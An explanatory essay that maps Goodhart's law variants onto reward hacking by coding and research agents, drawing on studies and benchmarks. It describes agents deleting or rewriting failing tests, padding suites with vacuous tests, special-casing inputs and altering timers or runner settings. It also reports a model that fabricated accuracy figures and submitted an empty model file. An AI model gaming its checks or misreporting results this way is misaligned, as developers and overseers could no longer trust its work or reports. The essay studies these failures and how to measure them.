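# Which variants of Goodhart's law language-model agents exhibit under weak optimization

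## Goodhart's law, its four variants and language-model agents

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone uses it to guide decisions. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in the volumes of a Sydney conference. The paper contains the first reference to what became Goodhart's law, according to a bibliography of research from the bank. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes Goodhart calling it "a throwaway line in a speech".

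Goodhart's point was narrower than the warning that correlation is not causation. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, explains it with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. The pattern is real, but it depends on customs that hold while nobody interferes. If a government tried to slow population growth by restricting ring sales, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the pattern would disappear. The version most people now quote is broader and goes back to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that any measure loses its value as a measure once people make it their target. That version applies to exam results and hospital statistics as well as to the money supply.

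Goodhart's law covers failures with different causes. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a LessWrong forum post, Garrabrant (2017) proposed that at least four mechanisms break a proxy when someone optimizes for it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A few months later, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) gave each mechanism a simple model and divided some into subtypes. They concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed, because neither he nor those who proposed related ideas, such as Campbell's law (that social indicators become corrupted as decisions come to depend on them), had formally defined their terms.

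### Coding and research agents

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a program around it, usually called a harness or scaffold, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the output and prompts the model for the next one. The commands can open files, change code, run tests or search the web. The loop ends when the model submits its work or the budget runs out.

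Suppose a developer maintains a library that reads dates, and it fails eight of its fifty tests. She asks a coding agent to make the test suite pass. The agent reads the failing tests, edits the date-reading function, runs the suite, sees that five still fail, and edits again.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) recreates this situation on a small scale. It puts an agent in a directory with four files: a statement of a programming problem, a solution template, a file of test cases, and a script that runs the solution on those cases. The agent can view, edit and run all four. *EvilGenie* also holds back 30 per cent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent they exist. Because the agent cannot fit its program to these held-out tests, they give a second estimate of whether the program works.

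A research agent works in the same kind of loop as the developer's agent, but it runs experiments instead of fixing bugs. It reads earlier work, proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and tries to improve on the result. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes several such agents. One keeps a population of candidate experiments and uses evolutionary selection to choose among them. Another redesigns the software that serves AI models to reduce delay in a simulator. Each agent needs a number to optimize. For the developer's agent that number is the share of tests passed, and for a research agent it may be benchmark accuracy, running speed or another model's rating.

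### Goal, proxy and regulator

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a system that can be in many possible states. The goal, G, is the true worth of each state, and the proxy, M, is its measured value. The regulator cares about G but has to act on M, because it lacks the knowledge to act on G directly. In their simplest model, the regulator accepts only states where M is at least some threshold c. Raising c is one way to increase optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process favours high proxy values compared with what it would otherwise produce.

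In the example, a state is one version of the date library. G is how well that version reads the dates its users will give it, M is the share of tests it passes, and the developer is the regulator, with c at 100 per cent. If a company trains a model by rewarding it whenever a suite passes, the company is the regulator. (The letters change from paper to paper. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the 2018 article, has U for the proxy and V for the goal, while Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, at one point use the same two letters the other way round.)

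The developer cannot check G directly. The Qwen Team (2026), which trains coding models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* that every test suite, marking scheme or reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) is a proxy for what people intend, "never the intent itself". People often cannot say what they expect until a program disappoints them. The team's training tasks show how a proxy can differ from the intent. An automated pipeline takes a change that programmers made to a public project, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and confirms that the tests fail before the repair and pass after it. The tests can therefore tell one broken version from one repaired version, but they may not cover everything the maintainers wanted, some of which may have been expressed only in private discussion or in the project's conventions. The team also found tests whose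 expected output contained a typing mistake, so a correct program would fail them.

The gap is wider for research. Akhbari notes that nobody can compute the true quality of a piece of research in practice. He calls the evaluator that scores the research the component "most exposed to gaming", because the system directly optimizes the evaluator's score.

### The four variants

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from selecting on a noisy measure. The simplest model is M = G + noise, with normally distributed noise. A state with a very high M probably has a high G, but probably also a lot of noise in its favour, so its true worth is predictably lower than its score. Suppose the developer runs the agent twenty times and keeps the version that passes the most tests, but a few of the tests are flaky, passing or failing by accidents of timing. The version she keeps is likely to be one of the better ones,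 but it is also likely to have been lucky on the flaky tests. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure is subject to this effect. Garrabrant nonetheless calls it by far the most benign of the four variants, because the highest-scoring option is still the best one to pick when nothing else is wrong.

*Extremal Goodhart* happens when selection is so strong that the regulator ends up with cases unlike those on which it learned to trust the measure. In one simple model, the goal G equals M + x when the measure M is at or below a threshold a, and M + y when M is above it. If y is much lower than x, a proxy that worked well in the ordinary range badly overstates the goal beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The break can also come from a rule fitted to ordinary data that was only approximately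 right, with errors too small to notice until selection moves far from that data.

Among the repairs programmers normally write, those that pass more tests tend to have fewer bugs. But suppose that three of the developer's fifty tests contradict the library's documentation, so that a repair that follows the documentation can pass at most 47. Any version that passes all 50 must violate the documentation, and we can't infer its quality from the pattern among ordinary repairs. Such versions may also be so rare that the overall correlation between score and quality remains strong even when they are included, a possibility that Garrabrant allows for in his model of the extremal case.

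*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone sees that M and G go together and intervenes to raise M by a route that does not pass through G. In the simplest case, the regulator sets M directly. Suppose the developer has noticed that releases with a full set of passing tests bring few complaints. Before the next release she marks the eight failing tests as passed, but the library still misreads the same dates. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe subtler forms, in which the regulator acts on something that influences both M and G, or on a link in the chain between them.

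In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of the causal variant. He remarked that most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where it would be a problem. A coding agent with permission to write to its own test file does act in such an environment.

*Adversarial Goodhart* adds a second party with its own goal. Once the regulator selects by M, that party gains by making high values of M coincide with what it wants, which weakens the link between M and the regulator's goal. Garrabrant's example is an aspiring basketball player who lies about his height to a team that recruits by height. The regulator can also cause the problem by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's metric. They call the result a cobra effect, after what they treat as a supposed case of people in colonial India breeding cobras to collect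 a British bounty on dead ones. In the developer's case, training might have left the agent with a tendency to pursue approval over working software. The agent might then work out that she runs the test suite but seldom reads the code, and put its effort into passing the tests.

The variants often occur together, and the same act can fall under different variants depending on who counts as the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant note in a footnote that a teacher who alters grades is a causal case if the teacher is the regulator, but a different case if the teacher is an agent whom somebody else is judging. For the same reason, researchers can reasonably disagree about which variant an agent exhibits when it edits its own tests.

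### Editing tests, padding metrics and taking shortcuts

People who study coding agents usually use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well on the proxy in ways that don't achieve the goal. The term covers many tricks, most of which fall into three categories.

An agent tampers when it changes the measuring tool and not the work being measured. It can delete a failing test, change the answer the test expects, or mark the test to be skipped. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a developer who complained that an assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". An agent can also leave the tests alone and interfere with the software that runs and scores them. The hacks catalogued in *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, include changes to the settings that determine which tests run and what counts as a pass. If the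 score is a running time, the agent can replace the clock used to measure it.

Padding a metric means adding material that raises the number without adding to what the number is meant to measure. The developer's library passes 42 of 50 tests, or 84 per cent. If the agent writes fifty new tests that only check that one equals one, the library passes 92 of 100 but handles dates exactly as before. *FrogNano* calls this kind of test a "vacuous self-authored test", one whose assertion cannot fail or has no connection to the code it supposedly checks. The paper's detectors record such tests but do not count them as hacks by themselves. Other kinds of score can be padded too. The Qwen Team warns that judges which read a web page's source code without running it can be exploited through sheer length.

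Shortcuts pass the tests without changing them or solving the problem. The simplest is special-casing, which means writing code that works only for the inputs in the visible tests. Zhong and colleagues illustrate it with a function that should decide whether a number is prime. They alter a test so that it wrongly requires the function to return "false" for 7, and a cheating program passes because it contains a line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7. Other programs open the test file while running and copy out the answers, or return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing coding benchmarks, suggests a mechanical first check that collects the numbers and strings in the agent's code and finds which also appear in the tests. A person then reviews each match, since an exact expected output is good evidence of special-casing,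 unlike a 0 or a standard error message.

Some shortcuts are harder to judge. An agent may write a program that searches small inputs exhaustively and returns 0 for every large one because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues class this as misaligned behaviour but do not call it reward hacking, since it might be the agent's best effort at a problem it could not solve. An agent may also find the original programmers' repair online and copy it. The Qwen Team counts this as hacking because it wants to reward the skill of finding a repair. The developer with the broken date library might be happy with the copied repair, since her G is a working library and the repair gives her one.

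### Two questions

The first question is which of the four mechanisms operate when agents do these things, and how much optimization each one needs. Demski and Garrabrant expect the variants to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. They wrote in general terms, before there were coding agents like today's to test the prediction on, and they were unsure where the boundaries between the variants lie. They thought a system that seizes control of its own reward signal might be an extremal case, a causal case or possibly a fifth type.

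The second question concerns only the extremal variant. Demski and Garrabrant call it "especially scary" because an optimizer can behave very differently in different contexts, with little or no warning. Under weak optimization, they write, one may not see the proxy break down at all. If a developer watches an agent make a few dozen attempts and never sees score and quality diverge, there may be no breakdown to find, or it may appear only under stronger optimization. Measurement is needed to tell whether any language-model agent has yet optimized hard enough to show one.

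## How to tell which variant an agent failure is

Suppose the developer's agent has fixed three of the eight failing tests in her date library and cannot fix the other five. It edits the test file, replacing the five expected dates with whatever the library currently returns. All fifty tests now pass, but the library still misreads the same dates. This edit is causal Goodhart if the agent is the regulator, and adversarial Goodhart if the developer is the regulator.

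### Who counts as the regulator

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal effects into three kinds, according to where the regulator intervenes. In a *shared cause intervention*, the regulator acts on something that drives both the metric and the goal. In their example, a teacher trains general test-taking skill. Scores on two different tests correlated partly because of that skill, so the training weakens the correlation. The pupils may be better off, but further pressure on the scores achieves less and can backfire. In an *intermediary intervention*, the regulator fixes a link in the chain between goal and metric. For the date library, that link might be the report file that the test runner writes and a dashboard reads. Anyone who overwrites the report gets fifty passes on the dashboard, whatever the library does. In *metric manipulation*, the regulator sets the metric and changes nothing else.

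If the agent is the regulator, the edit is metric manipulation. The agent had a number to steer by and set it by hand.

The developer can also be treated as the regulator. She asked for a passing suite, or a company trained the agent by rewarding passing suites, so the agent's goal includes her metric. The agent then looks for a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked or assumed was constant, and changes it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *normal cobra effect* and classify it as adversarial Goodhart. The agent's edit to the test file fits because the developer assumed the file was constant. They also call the normal cobra effect "a form of causal Goodhart using metric manipulation", so both labels can apply.

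Their *non-causal cobra effect* covers an agent that responds to the same incentive without interfering with anything. For example, it might write thirty repairs, run the tests on each, and submit the one that scores highest. The agent's own search then exposes the developer to a regressional or extremal effect. Another adversarial kind needs no incentive, because the agent already has its own goal, knows how the regulator will select, and arranges to be selected.

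Calling the edit causal Goodhart on the agent's part assumes that the agent was aiming for a working library and used the tests as a guide. That is hard to believe of a capable model. Garrabrant observed in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that people usually avoid naive causal errors, and that most examples he could think of sounded silly, such as eating caviar to become rich. A model that can write date-reading code can presumably also tell that changing an expected date doesn't fix the library. If so, the agent made no causal error. It was trying to make every test pass, and the measure that failed was the developer's. Akhbari avoids the question of the agent's intentions by treating reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, which places the weakness in the test suite that accepted the edit. This helps a developer decide what to fix, but it can't settle whether the agent was confused or was indifferent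 to whether the library worked.

### The boat race

In 2019 two AI safety researchers proposed another way to sort failures, by the point at which the designer's wishes got lost. For the date library, the first stage is everything the developer would want from it. The second is the best approximation her chosen formalism allows, which here is the best suite of fifty tests anyone could write. The third is the fifty tests she wrote, the fourth is the test file and runner as they exist on disk, and the last is what the agent does.

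Each loss corresponds to a variant of Goodhart's law. The loss from what even the best possible test suite leaves out is regressional. The difference between the best suite and hers is extremal. The difference between her tests as designed and the writable file that holds them is causal. The last gap, between the software on disk and the agent's behaviour, covers robustness failures such as unsafe exploration.

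On this mapping, the extremal category is large. It includes side effects, as when a careless plan scores as high as a careful one because the reward doesn't account for broken vases. It also includes specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

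The mapping's example of specification gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed the score would reflect progress towards finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. In the mapping's terms, following the course is only a local maximum of the score, meaning that it scores higher than similar routes. The global maximum is circling the lagoon, where the score no longer tracks progress towards finishing.

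If that is right, extremal Goodhart was documented by 2016, long before language models worked as coding agents. A coding agent that special-cases a visible test would be another instance of a known effect. It would still be worth asking how much optimization pressure it takes to produce the effect in such agents, and whether it appears without warning.

The extremal label is open to challenge, though. OpenAI's account describes the trained agent, not how often its boat finished the race at successive stages of training. The case for the label therefore rests on where the targets lay, without data showing that the boat finished less often as training continued. Circling also raises the score without the boat finishing the race, which is close to the definition of causal Goodhart. The mapping, however, reserves the causal label for tampering. In its example, an agent rewarded for delivering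 diamonds changes the reward function so that rocks count too. By this standard, special-casing is extremal because it leaves the developer's tests unchanged, while editing the test file is causal. But Krakovna and colleagues count reward tampering as a specification gaming problem, so the term "specification gaming" does not reliably identify one variant.

The mapping's proposers were not sure that the choice of formalism marks the boundary between regressional and extremal effects, because a badly chosen formalism can be systematically wrong and so cause extremal effects. They also could not give adversarial Goodhart a single place in the mapping, since an adversary can exploit any of the gaps.

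### Objections to the four categories

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum reply to Garrabrant, argues that the regressional variant is hardly what the law was about. Suppose taller people are better at basketball on average, at every height, but height predicts skill only loosely. A coach who picks by height will miss the best player. But height is as good a guide among the very tall as among everyone else, so the regularity has not collapsed. The reply would reserve the name Goodhart for failures beyond the error expected from an imperfect correlation.

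According to the same reply, the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and it is unclear whether an agent that corrupts its own reward signal belongs with executives who inflate earnings reports to collect bonuses. A more tentative objection is that three of the categories describe statistical relationships while the adversarial one describes agents, which makes it hard to show that the four do not overlap.

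Manheim replied in the discussion below it that he and Garrabrant had always found the adversarial variant less clear than the others. His later work on multi-agent systems had persuaded him that every failure in them is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This answers much of the objection about overlap, because a failure can be both causal and adversarial: "causal" describes how the score diverged from the goal, and "adversarial" describes whose goal led to the divergence.

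Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, replaces the four variants with a scheme that sorts failures by what the optimizer got wrong about the world. The optimizer may have missed a cause or imagined one (structure), misjudged how strongly one thing affects another (function), or misjudged the spread of random errors (randomness). The developer made a mistake of structure because she overlooked that the agent could affect the test file. The scheme is less useful for explaining the agent's behavior, since Mateusz traces every Goodhart failure to a misunderstanding, while Manheim and Garrabrant hold that a causal effect can occur without any false belief.

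### Choosing among options and acting on the world

Much of the confusion over labels arises because "optimization" refers to two different processes, which Abram Demski distinguishes in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try any option, gets feedback on each one, and is judged only by its final choice. A control process follows a single path, and each step changes which steps are possible next. Demski's standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot go back and fly a different route.

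Manheim and Garrabrant note that regressional and extremal effects require selection pressure but no intervention by the regulator, whereas a causal effect requires an intervention. Within one run, a coding agent mostly intervenes, since every file it changes alters the directory it works in next. A developer who starts twenty runs and keeps the best is selecting. If the agent edits a test, the edit can therefore be a causal effect within that run and part of an extremal effect across all twenty.

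The distinction between selection and control isn't sharp, as Demski says himself. A chess program controls a game by searching through possible moves, and designers often find good controllers by search. He suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. The distinction is even less clear for a coding agent, because it can restore an earlier copy of the directory and try again.

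### A test for each variant

The variants predict different results when the selection, the agent's access or its knowledge changes. All the tests below need an estimate of the goal, and it must be one the agent did not optimize. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends a second proxy whose errors are independent of those in the first. Held-out tests can serve, provided the same misreading of the requirements did not shape both them and the tests the agent optimized. However, Gabor and colleagues found that a language model judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous reward hacking, and that held-out tests improved on it only minimally.

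| Variant | What to change | Result that supports the label | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Select harder on the proxy | The goal keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy | Selection may be too weak to reach a break; rare, huge errors can make plain noise look like a break |
| Extremal | Select harder on the proxy | The goal turns down or drops suddenly | Huge random errors or a few tampered candidates give the same curve |
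| Causal | Let the regulator sample and rank candidates, but not alter anything | The failure disappears | An agent may have tampered before the candidates reach the ranking |
| Adversarial | Keep the agent from knowing the proxy | The failure shrinks | Hiding the proxy also removes the means of tampering and the feedback that honest work needs |

The regressional and extremal tests both depend on the level of the goal, not on the gap between proxy and goal. In the simple model where the proxy M is the goal G plus normally distributed noise with the same variance as G, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of goal on average. The gap therefore keeps widening even though harder selection keeps raising the expected goal. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, measures the gap between scores on visible and held-out tests. Among its runs with the Codex agent, the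 gap was largest under a search method that retains the candidate with the best visible score. This result fits either variant, and telling them apart requires knowing whether the held-out score fell as the search went on.

A weaker correlation among the top scorers also proves little. Correlation usually drops within a narrow range of scores, as the forum reply to Garrabrant concedes, even if the underlying relationship is unchanged.

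In Garrabrant's model of the extremal case, the goal first rises and then falls back as selection on the proxy gets stronger. The proxy and the goal are correlated, but no point can lie outside a large circle around the average. Picking the highest proxy value from a modest sample finds a point that is high on both, while picking it from an enormous sample finds one at the edge of the circle, where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is only average. In Manheim and Garrabrant's regime-change model, the goal drops as the proxy crosses a threshold and then starts rising again, so an experimenter who measures at only a few points could miss the drop.

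Noise alone can produce this turn. Suppose a research agent tries to speed up a program, and once in a thousand runs a faulty timer records an enormous random speed. Picking the fastest of ten programs works well, but the fastest of fifty thousand is almost certain to be a timer fault, and its real speed will be about average. The goal rises and then falls only because the agent is selecting on random error. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi's *On the strength of goodhart's law* describes formal work whose main distinction is between proxies that are worth optimizing and proxies whose optimization harms the goal. In this example, that distinction separates cases within the regressional variant.

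Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the regulator intervenes to produce a high proxy value or samples a world that has one. He writes that causal Goodhart goes away if the regulator only samples. His example is choosing between algorithms by their results on some test inputs, which is safe because the choice doesn't affect how well any of them performs.

The adversarial test follows from his suggestion that secrecy can protect a proxy, at least against adversaries that are not superintelligent. The result can be hard to interpret, as an experiment at Microsoft shows. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a web data table as a reusable library for a different framework. Their 222 tests operated a demo application. The researchers expected the demo to build its table from the library's components, but the tests did not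 check this. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered genuine but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In twelve more runs, the agents could run the tests and learn which ones failed, but never saw the test code. The agents used the tests in eleven of these runs, and passed 221 or 222 each time.

In seven of the eleven runs, however, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo, and the library's version was missing or unused. The researchers confirmed this by disabling library code. In one such run, they disabled the library's column-resizing function and all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a run where the demo did use the library, the same change broke 12 of the 29. The one agent that had access to the tests but never ran them delivered a working library without this defect, and passed 161 tests.

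The failure vanished when the agents did not use the metric, which is a positive result on the adversarial test but weak evidence of a hostile goal. Ma and colleagues do not think the agents cheated, since the tests were honest and any correct library would have passed them all. An agent that did not want to mislead anyone could still stop working once its only source of feedback showed success. The study covers just 18 runs, but it establishes that hiding the test code is not enough for the adversarial test, because the agents could get all the information they needed from pass and fail messages.

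### The four tests applied to one edit

Suppose the developer starts again from the original library, which passes 42 of the 50 tests. In one run in twenty, the agent repairs nothing and edits the eight failing tests. In every other run, it makes an honest attempt and repairs from zero to six of the failures, with each number equally likely. She keeps the run with the highest reported score. Let G be the number of her original tests that the library passes.

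With a single run, G averages 44.9. If the developer picks the best of five, it rises to 46.1. With twenty runs it falls to 44.1, because there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one run contains edited tests, and a run with edited tests is always selected. With sixty runs it is 42.3, barely better than the library she started with. The regressional test fails and the extremal test comes out positive, but no single run was extreme. The agent edited the tests in one run in twenty, and selecting from more runs made the developer more likely to end up with one of those.

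For the causal test, she copies only the library code out of each run and scores it against her own untouched test file. The failure disappears, and the highest-scoring code is the best repair. If she instead ranks whole directories, including their edited test files, the failure remains, and she could wrongly conclude that it was not causal.

Zhong and colleagues ran experiments that resemble the adversarial test. When they hid the tests from agents, cheating fell to near zero, although the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. In another condition the agents could read the tests, but any changes they made to them were undone before scoring. This stopped them from cheating by editing the tests, even though they still knew what the tests contained, so write access is enough to explain that kind of cheating. Special-casing continued under read-only access but required the tests to be visible,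 so it is the better candidate for an effect of knowledge. On one set of tasks, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 per cent to 1 per cent, which would be surprising if the model had a settled goal opposed to the user's.

The developer's edited test is therefore best described as causal in mechanism. It is also a normal cobra effect if the agent was responding to her demand for passing tests. The downturn at twenty runs is real, but she can remove it by restoring one file, without reducing the selection pressure.

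## Where the optimization pressure on an agent comes from

The developer's example assumed a one-in-twenty rate of test editing. A real agent's rate depends heavily on its training. Four processes put optimization pressure on a coding agent: imitation and reinforcement learning during training, then trial and error within a session and sometimes an outer search loop during use.

### The four sources

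Pretraining teaches a model to imitate. A company adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives high probability to each next word in a huge collection of text and code, most of which people wrote. The proxy is resemblance to that collection, and nobody checks at this stage whether the code works. A model with only this training repairs a date library roughly the way programmers do, including the shortcuts they take. Companies often add supervised fine-tuning, a shorter round of imitation on selected examples. If those examples come from a stronger model, the new model picks up that model's habits too.

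Reinforcement learning optimizes a score. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program changes the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the graders in common use. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers. An AI judge can replace those people, but the score then fails to reflect whatever the judge misses. For code and mathematics, the grader can be a program such as a test suite, which rewards a correct final result regardless of how the model reached it. Wang and colleagues propose that strong training drives a model towards outputs where the grader is unreliable, because high scores are easier to get there. They call this "optimization amplification".

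The agent also optimizes while it works, at the developer's request, by repeatedly editing files and running tests. Its proxy is the output of the tests it can run. Its weights stay the same, and only the files and the session record change. Akhbari points out that a system that stores nothing between runs has to relearn in each run what it learned in the last, so this kind of pressure ends with the session.

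An outer search loop is a program that calls the agent repeatedly, carries results from one run to the next, and uses a score to decide which candidate to keep or refine. Whoever writes the loop chooses the score. The simplest version, best-of-n, draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The Automated Alignment Researcher, one of the research systems Akhbari describes, searches for new algorithms by repeatedly moving to whatever raises a single reward number. Other programs rewrite their own harness and keep the changes that improve a benchmark result. Optimization pressure can build up in such a loop even if every run is short.

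### Measuring pressure in nats

Researchers often express optimization pressure as a KL divergence, a measure of how far an optimized distribution has moved from its starting distribution. It is the average, over the optimized agent's outputs, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, and it is measured in nats. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, if an output that used to appear 1 per cent of the time becomes certain.

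For best-of-n there is an exact formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the fraction of possible outputs that score below a given output. Any of the n draws could produce that output, and the other n − 1 draws must all score lower for it to be selected, so selection multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The formula is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs.

The result grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.8 nats for best-of-16 to about 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and about 10 for best-of-60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, drew up to 60,000 answers and used a reward model to pick the best. For a coding agent the formula gives only an upper limit, because it assumes that no two candidates tie. If all sixteen versions of the date library pass all fifty tests, choosing one at random applies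 no pressure.

Gao and colleagues found that nats don't work for comparing a search loop with a training run. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to damage them. They explain that changes to a model that are unrelated to the reward still add to the KL, while a very small change in the right place can alter behaviour substantially.

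The KL divergence between an agent before and after training can be a poor measure of how much more the agent games its tests. Suppose the agent ends every program with a comment, chosen from a thousand equally likely wordings. Training it to always use one wording moves it 6.9 nats, further than best-of-1,000 sampling does, without affecting any test. Training that only raises the rate at which it edits tests from 5 to 50 per cent moves it just 0.8 nats.

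Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another measure of optimization pressure, and the two methods looked much more alike when compared this way. But the score is a poor measure for an agent that can tamper, because one edit to the test file raises the developer's score from 42 to 50, and a long search for honest repairs might raise it by the same amount.

### What "weakly optimizing" can mean

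Demski and Garrabrant warned that a proxy's breakdown may stay hidden under weak optimization. Whether that applies to today's agents depends on what "weak" means. It can mean that the agent or its user considers few candidates, as in a single session with a dozen edits. It can mean that behaviour has moved little from a starting distribution, measured in nats. Or it can mean that the agent has low competence or persistence, so it gives up before it finds a good repair or a good exploit.

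An agent can be weak in one of these senses and strong in another, because training may already have done the search. If an agent hacks in one attempt out of a hundred, a search loop would need about 320 attempts for a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one hack. In an experiment described below, a small model hacked in 96 per cent of its single attempts after reinforcement learning. Someone who takes a single sample from that model applies zero nats of selection pressure relative to the trained model, even though its behaviour is already far from that of the model before training.

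Gao and colleagues studied the opposite combination, an extensive search with weak models. They selected among as many as 60,000 candidates but judged the models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. So neither a count of candidates nor a modest score on an ability test is enough on its own to establish that an agent is a weak optimizer.

### Quantilizers and the base rate of hacks

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the AI safety institute MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a way to limit optimization. It starts from a base distribution of actions, for instance actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks those actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

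A quantilizer is useful because it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, which *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states as a lemma. Suppose hacks make up 1 per cent of the base distribution and q is 0.1. Even if every hack scores in the top tenth, the quantilizer hacks at most 10 per cent of the time, because hacks make up only a tenth of that top tenth. At q = 0.01 the limit is 100 per cent, so the bound guarantees nothing.

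Picking at random from the top tenth of runs can make a behavior at most ten times as likely. Test editing can reach this limit, because an edited suite passes every test. If 5% of the developer's runs edit the tests, she would pick one of them half the time. Similarly, best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely.

The limit is the base rate multiplied by 1/q, so halving the base rate of hacks lowers it as much as doubling q. The same multiplication applies to harm in general. According to MIRI's account of Taylor's paper, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of the base distribution.

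Carey showed that a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance when the proxy can overstate performance without limit but understate it only by a bounded amount, and the base behaviour is adequate on average. If the overstatement is bounded and the understatement is not, either plain imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, with recordings of human play as the base distribution. The agents that maximized the proxy gamed it in all three, and the quantilizers beat them each time. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better at a hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only case with a theoretical guarantee.

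The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that a language model trained on human text is an obvious candidate for the base distribution, since one can sample from it many times and return the best output. But the post is sceptical about the benefit, because harder selection makes the outputs more capable but also moves them away from the ordinary human behaviour that made the base distribution trustworthy. A further problem with a commercial coding agent is that its base distribution is no longer human text. The company has already trained the model with reinforcement learning, which may have changed how often it hacks.

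### How training could change the base rate

Wang and colleagues give the standard training objective for learning from human feedback as the expected reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a reference model. If training optimized this objective exactly, with a grader that only passes or fails outputs, every passing output would become more likely by the same factor relative to every failing one. The ratio of hacks to honest passes would therefore be the same as in the reference model.

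On an easy problem, a model might solve the task honestly in 20 per cent of attempts and hack in 1 per cent. If heavy training eliminated the failures but kept the ratio of hacks to honest solutions, about 5 per cent of its attempts would be hacks. On a hard problem, the model might succeed honestly in only 0.1 per cent of attempts and still hack in 1 per cent, and the same training would leave it hacking 91 per cent of the time. Training can also change the ratio, because a trick learned on one problem may carry over to others, while an honest answer usually has to be worked out afresh each time.

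### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared 13 models trained in different ways. He gave each model a command line, a Python interpreter and fifteen minutes per task. The tasks included cleaning event records, tracing faults through server logs and speeding up programs. Every task could be solved honestly, but the workspace also contained shortcuts, such as a forgotten file of precomputed answers. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the workspace recomputed the correct results, and Thaman used fixed rules to search each run's log for exploits. He checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with the rules on 47.

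In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions and worked out that the script never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited the tasks in 13.9 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 10.0 to 18.5), compared with 0.6 per cent (0.1 to 2.6) for DeepSeek-V3. The two models share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 was then trained mainly with supervised fine-tuning, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

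The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in all their training after pretraining. Thaman therefore calls it observational, though he still considers it strong evidence about training dominated by reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of AI evaluation, calls it only "suggestive". DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning may have suppressed hacks that DeepSeek-R1-Zero never learned to avoid, and separating this effect from that of reinforcement learning would require measuring the pretrained model.

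The breakdown by task type also deserves caution. Each type has 60 observations (ten instances of six steps), so a single exploit would be 1.7 per cent, yet the paper reports 0.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 on one type. The overall gap is too wide for this discrepancy to explain.

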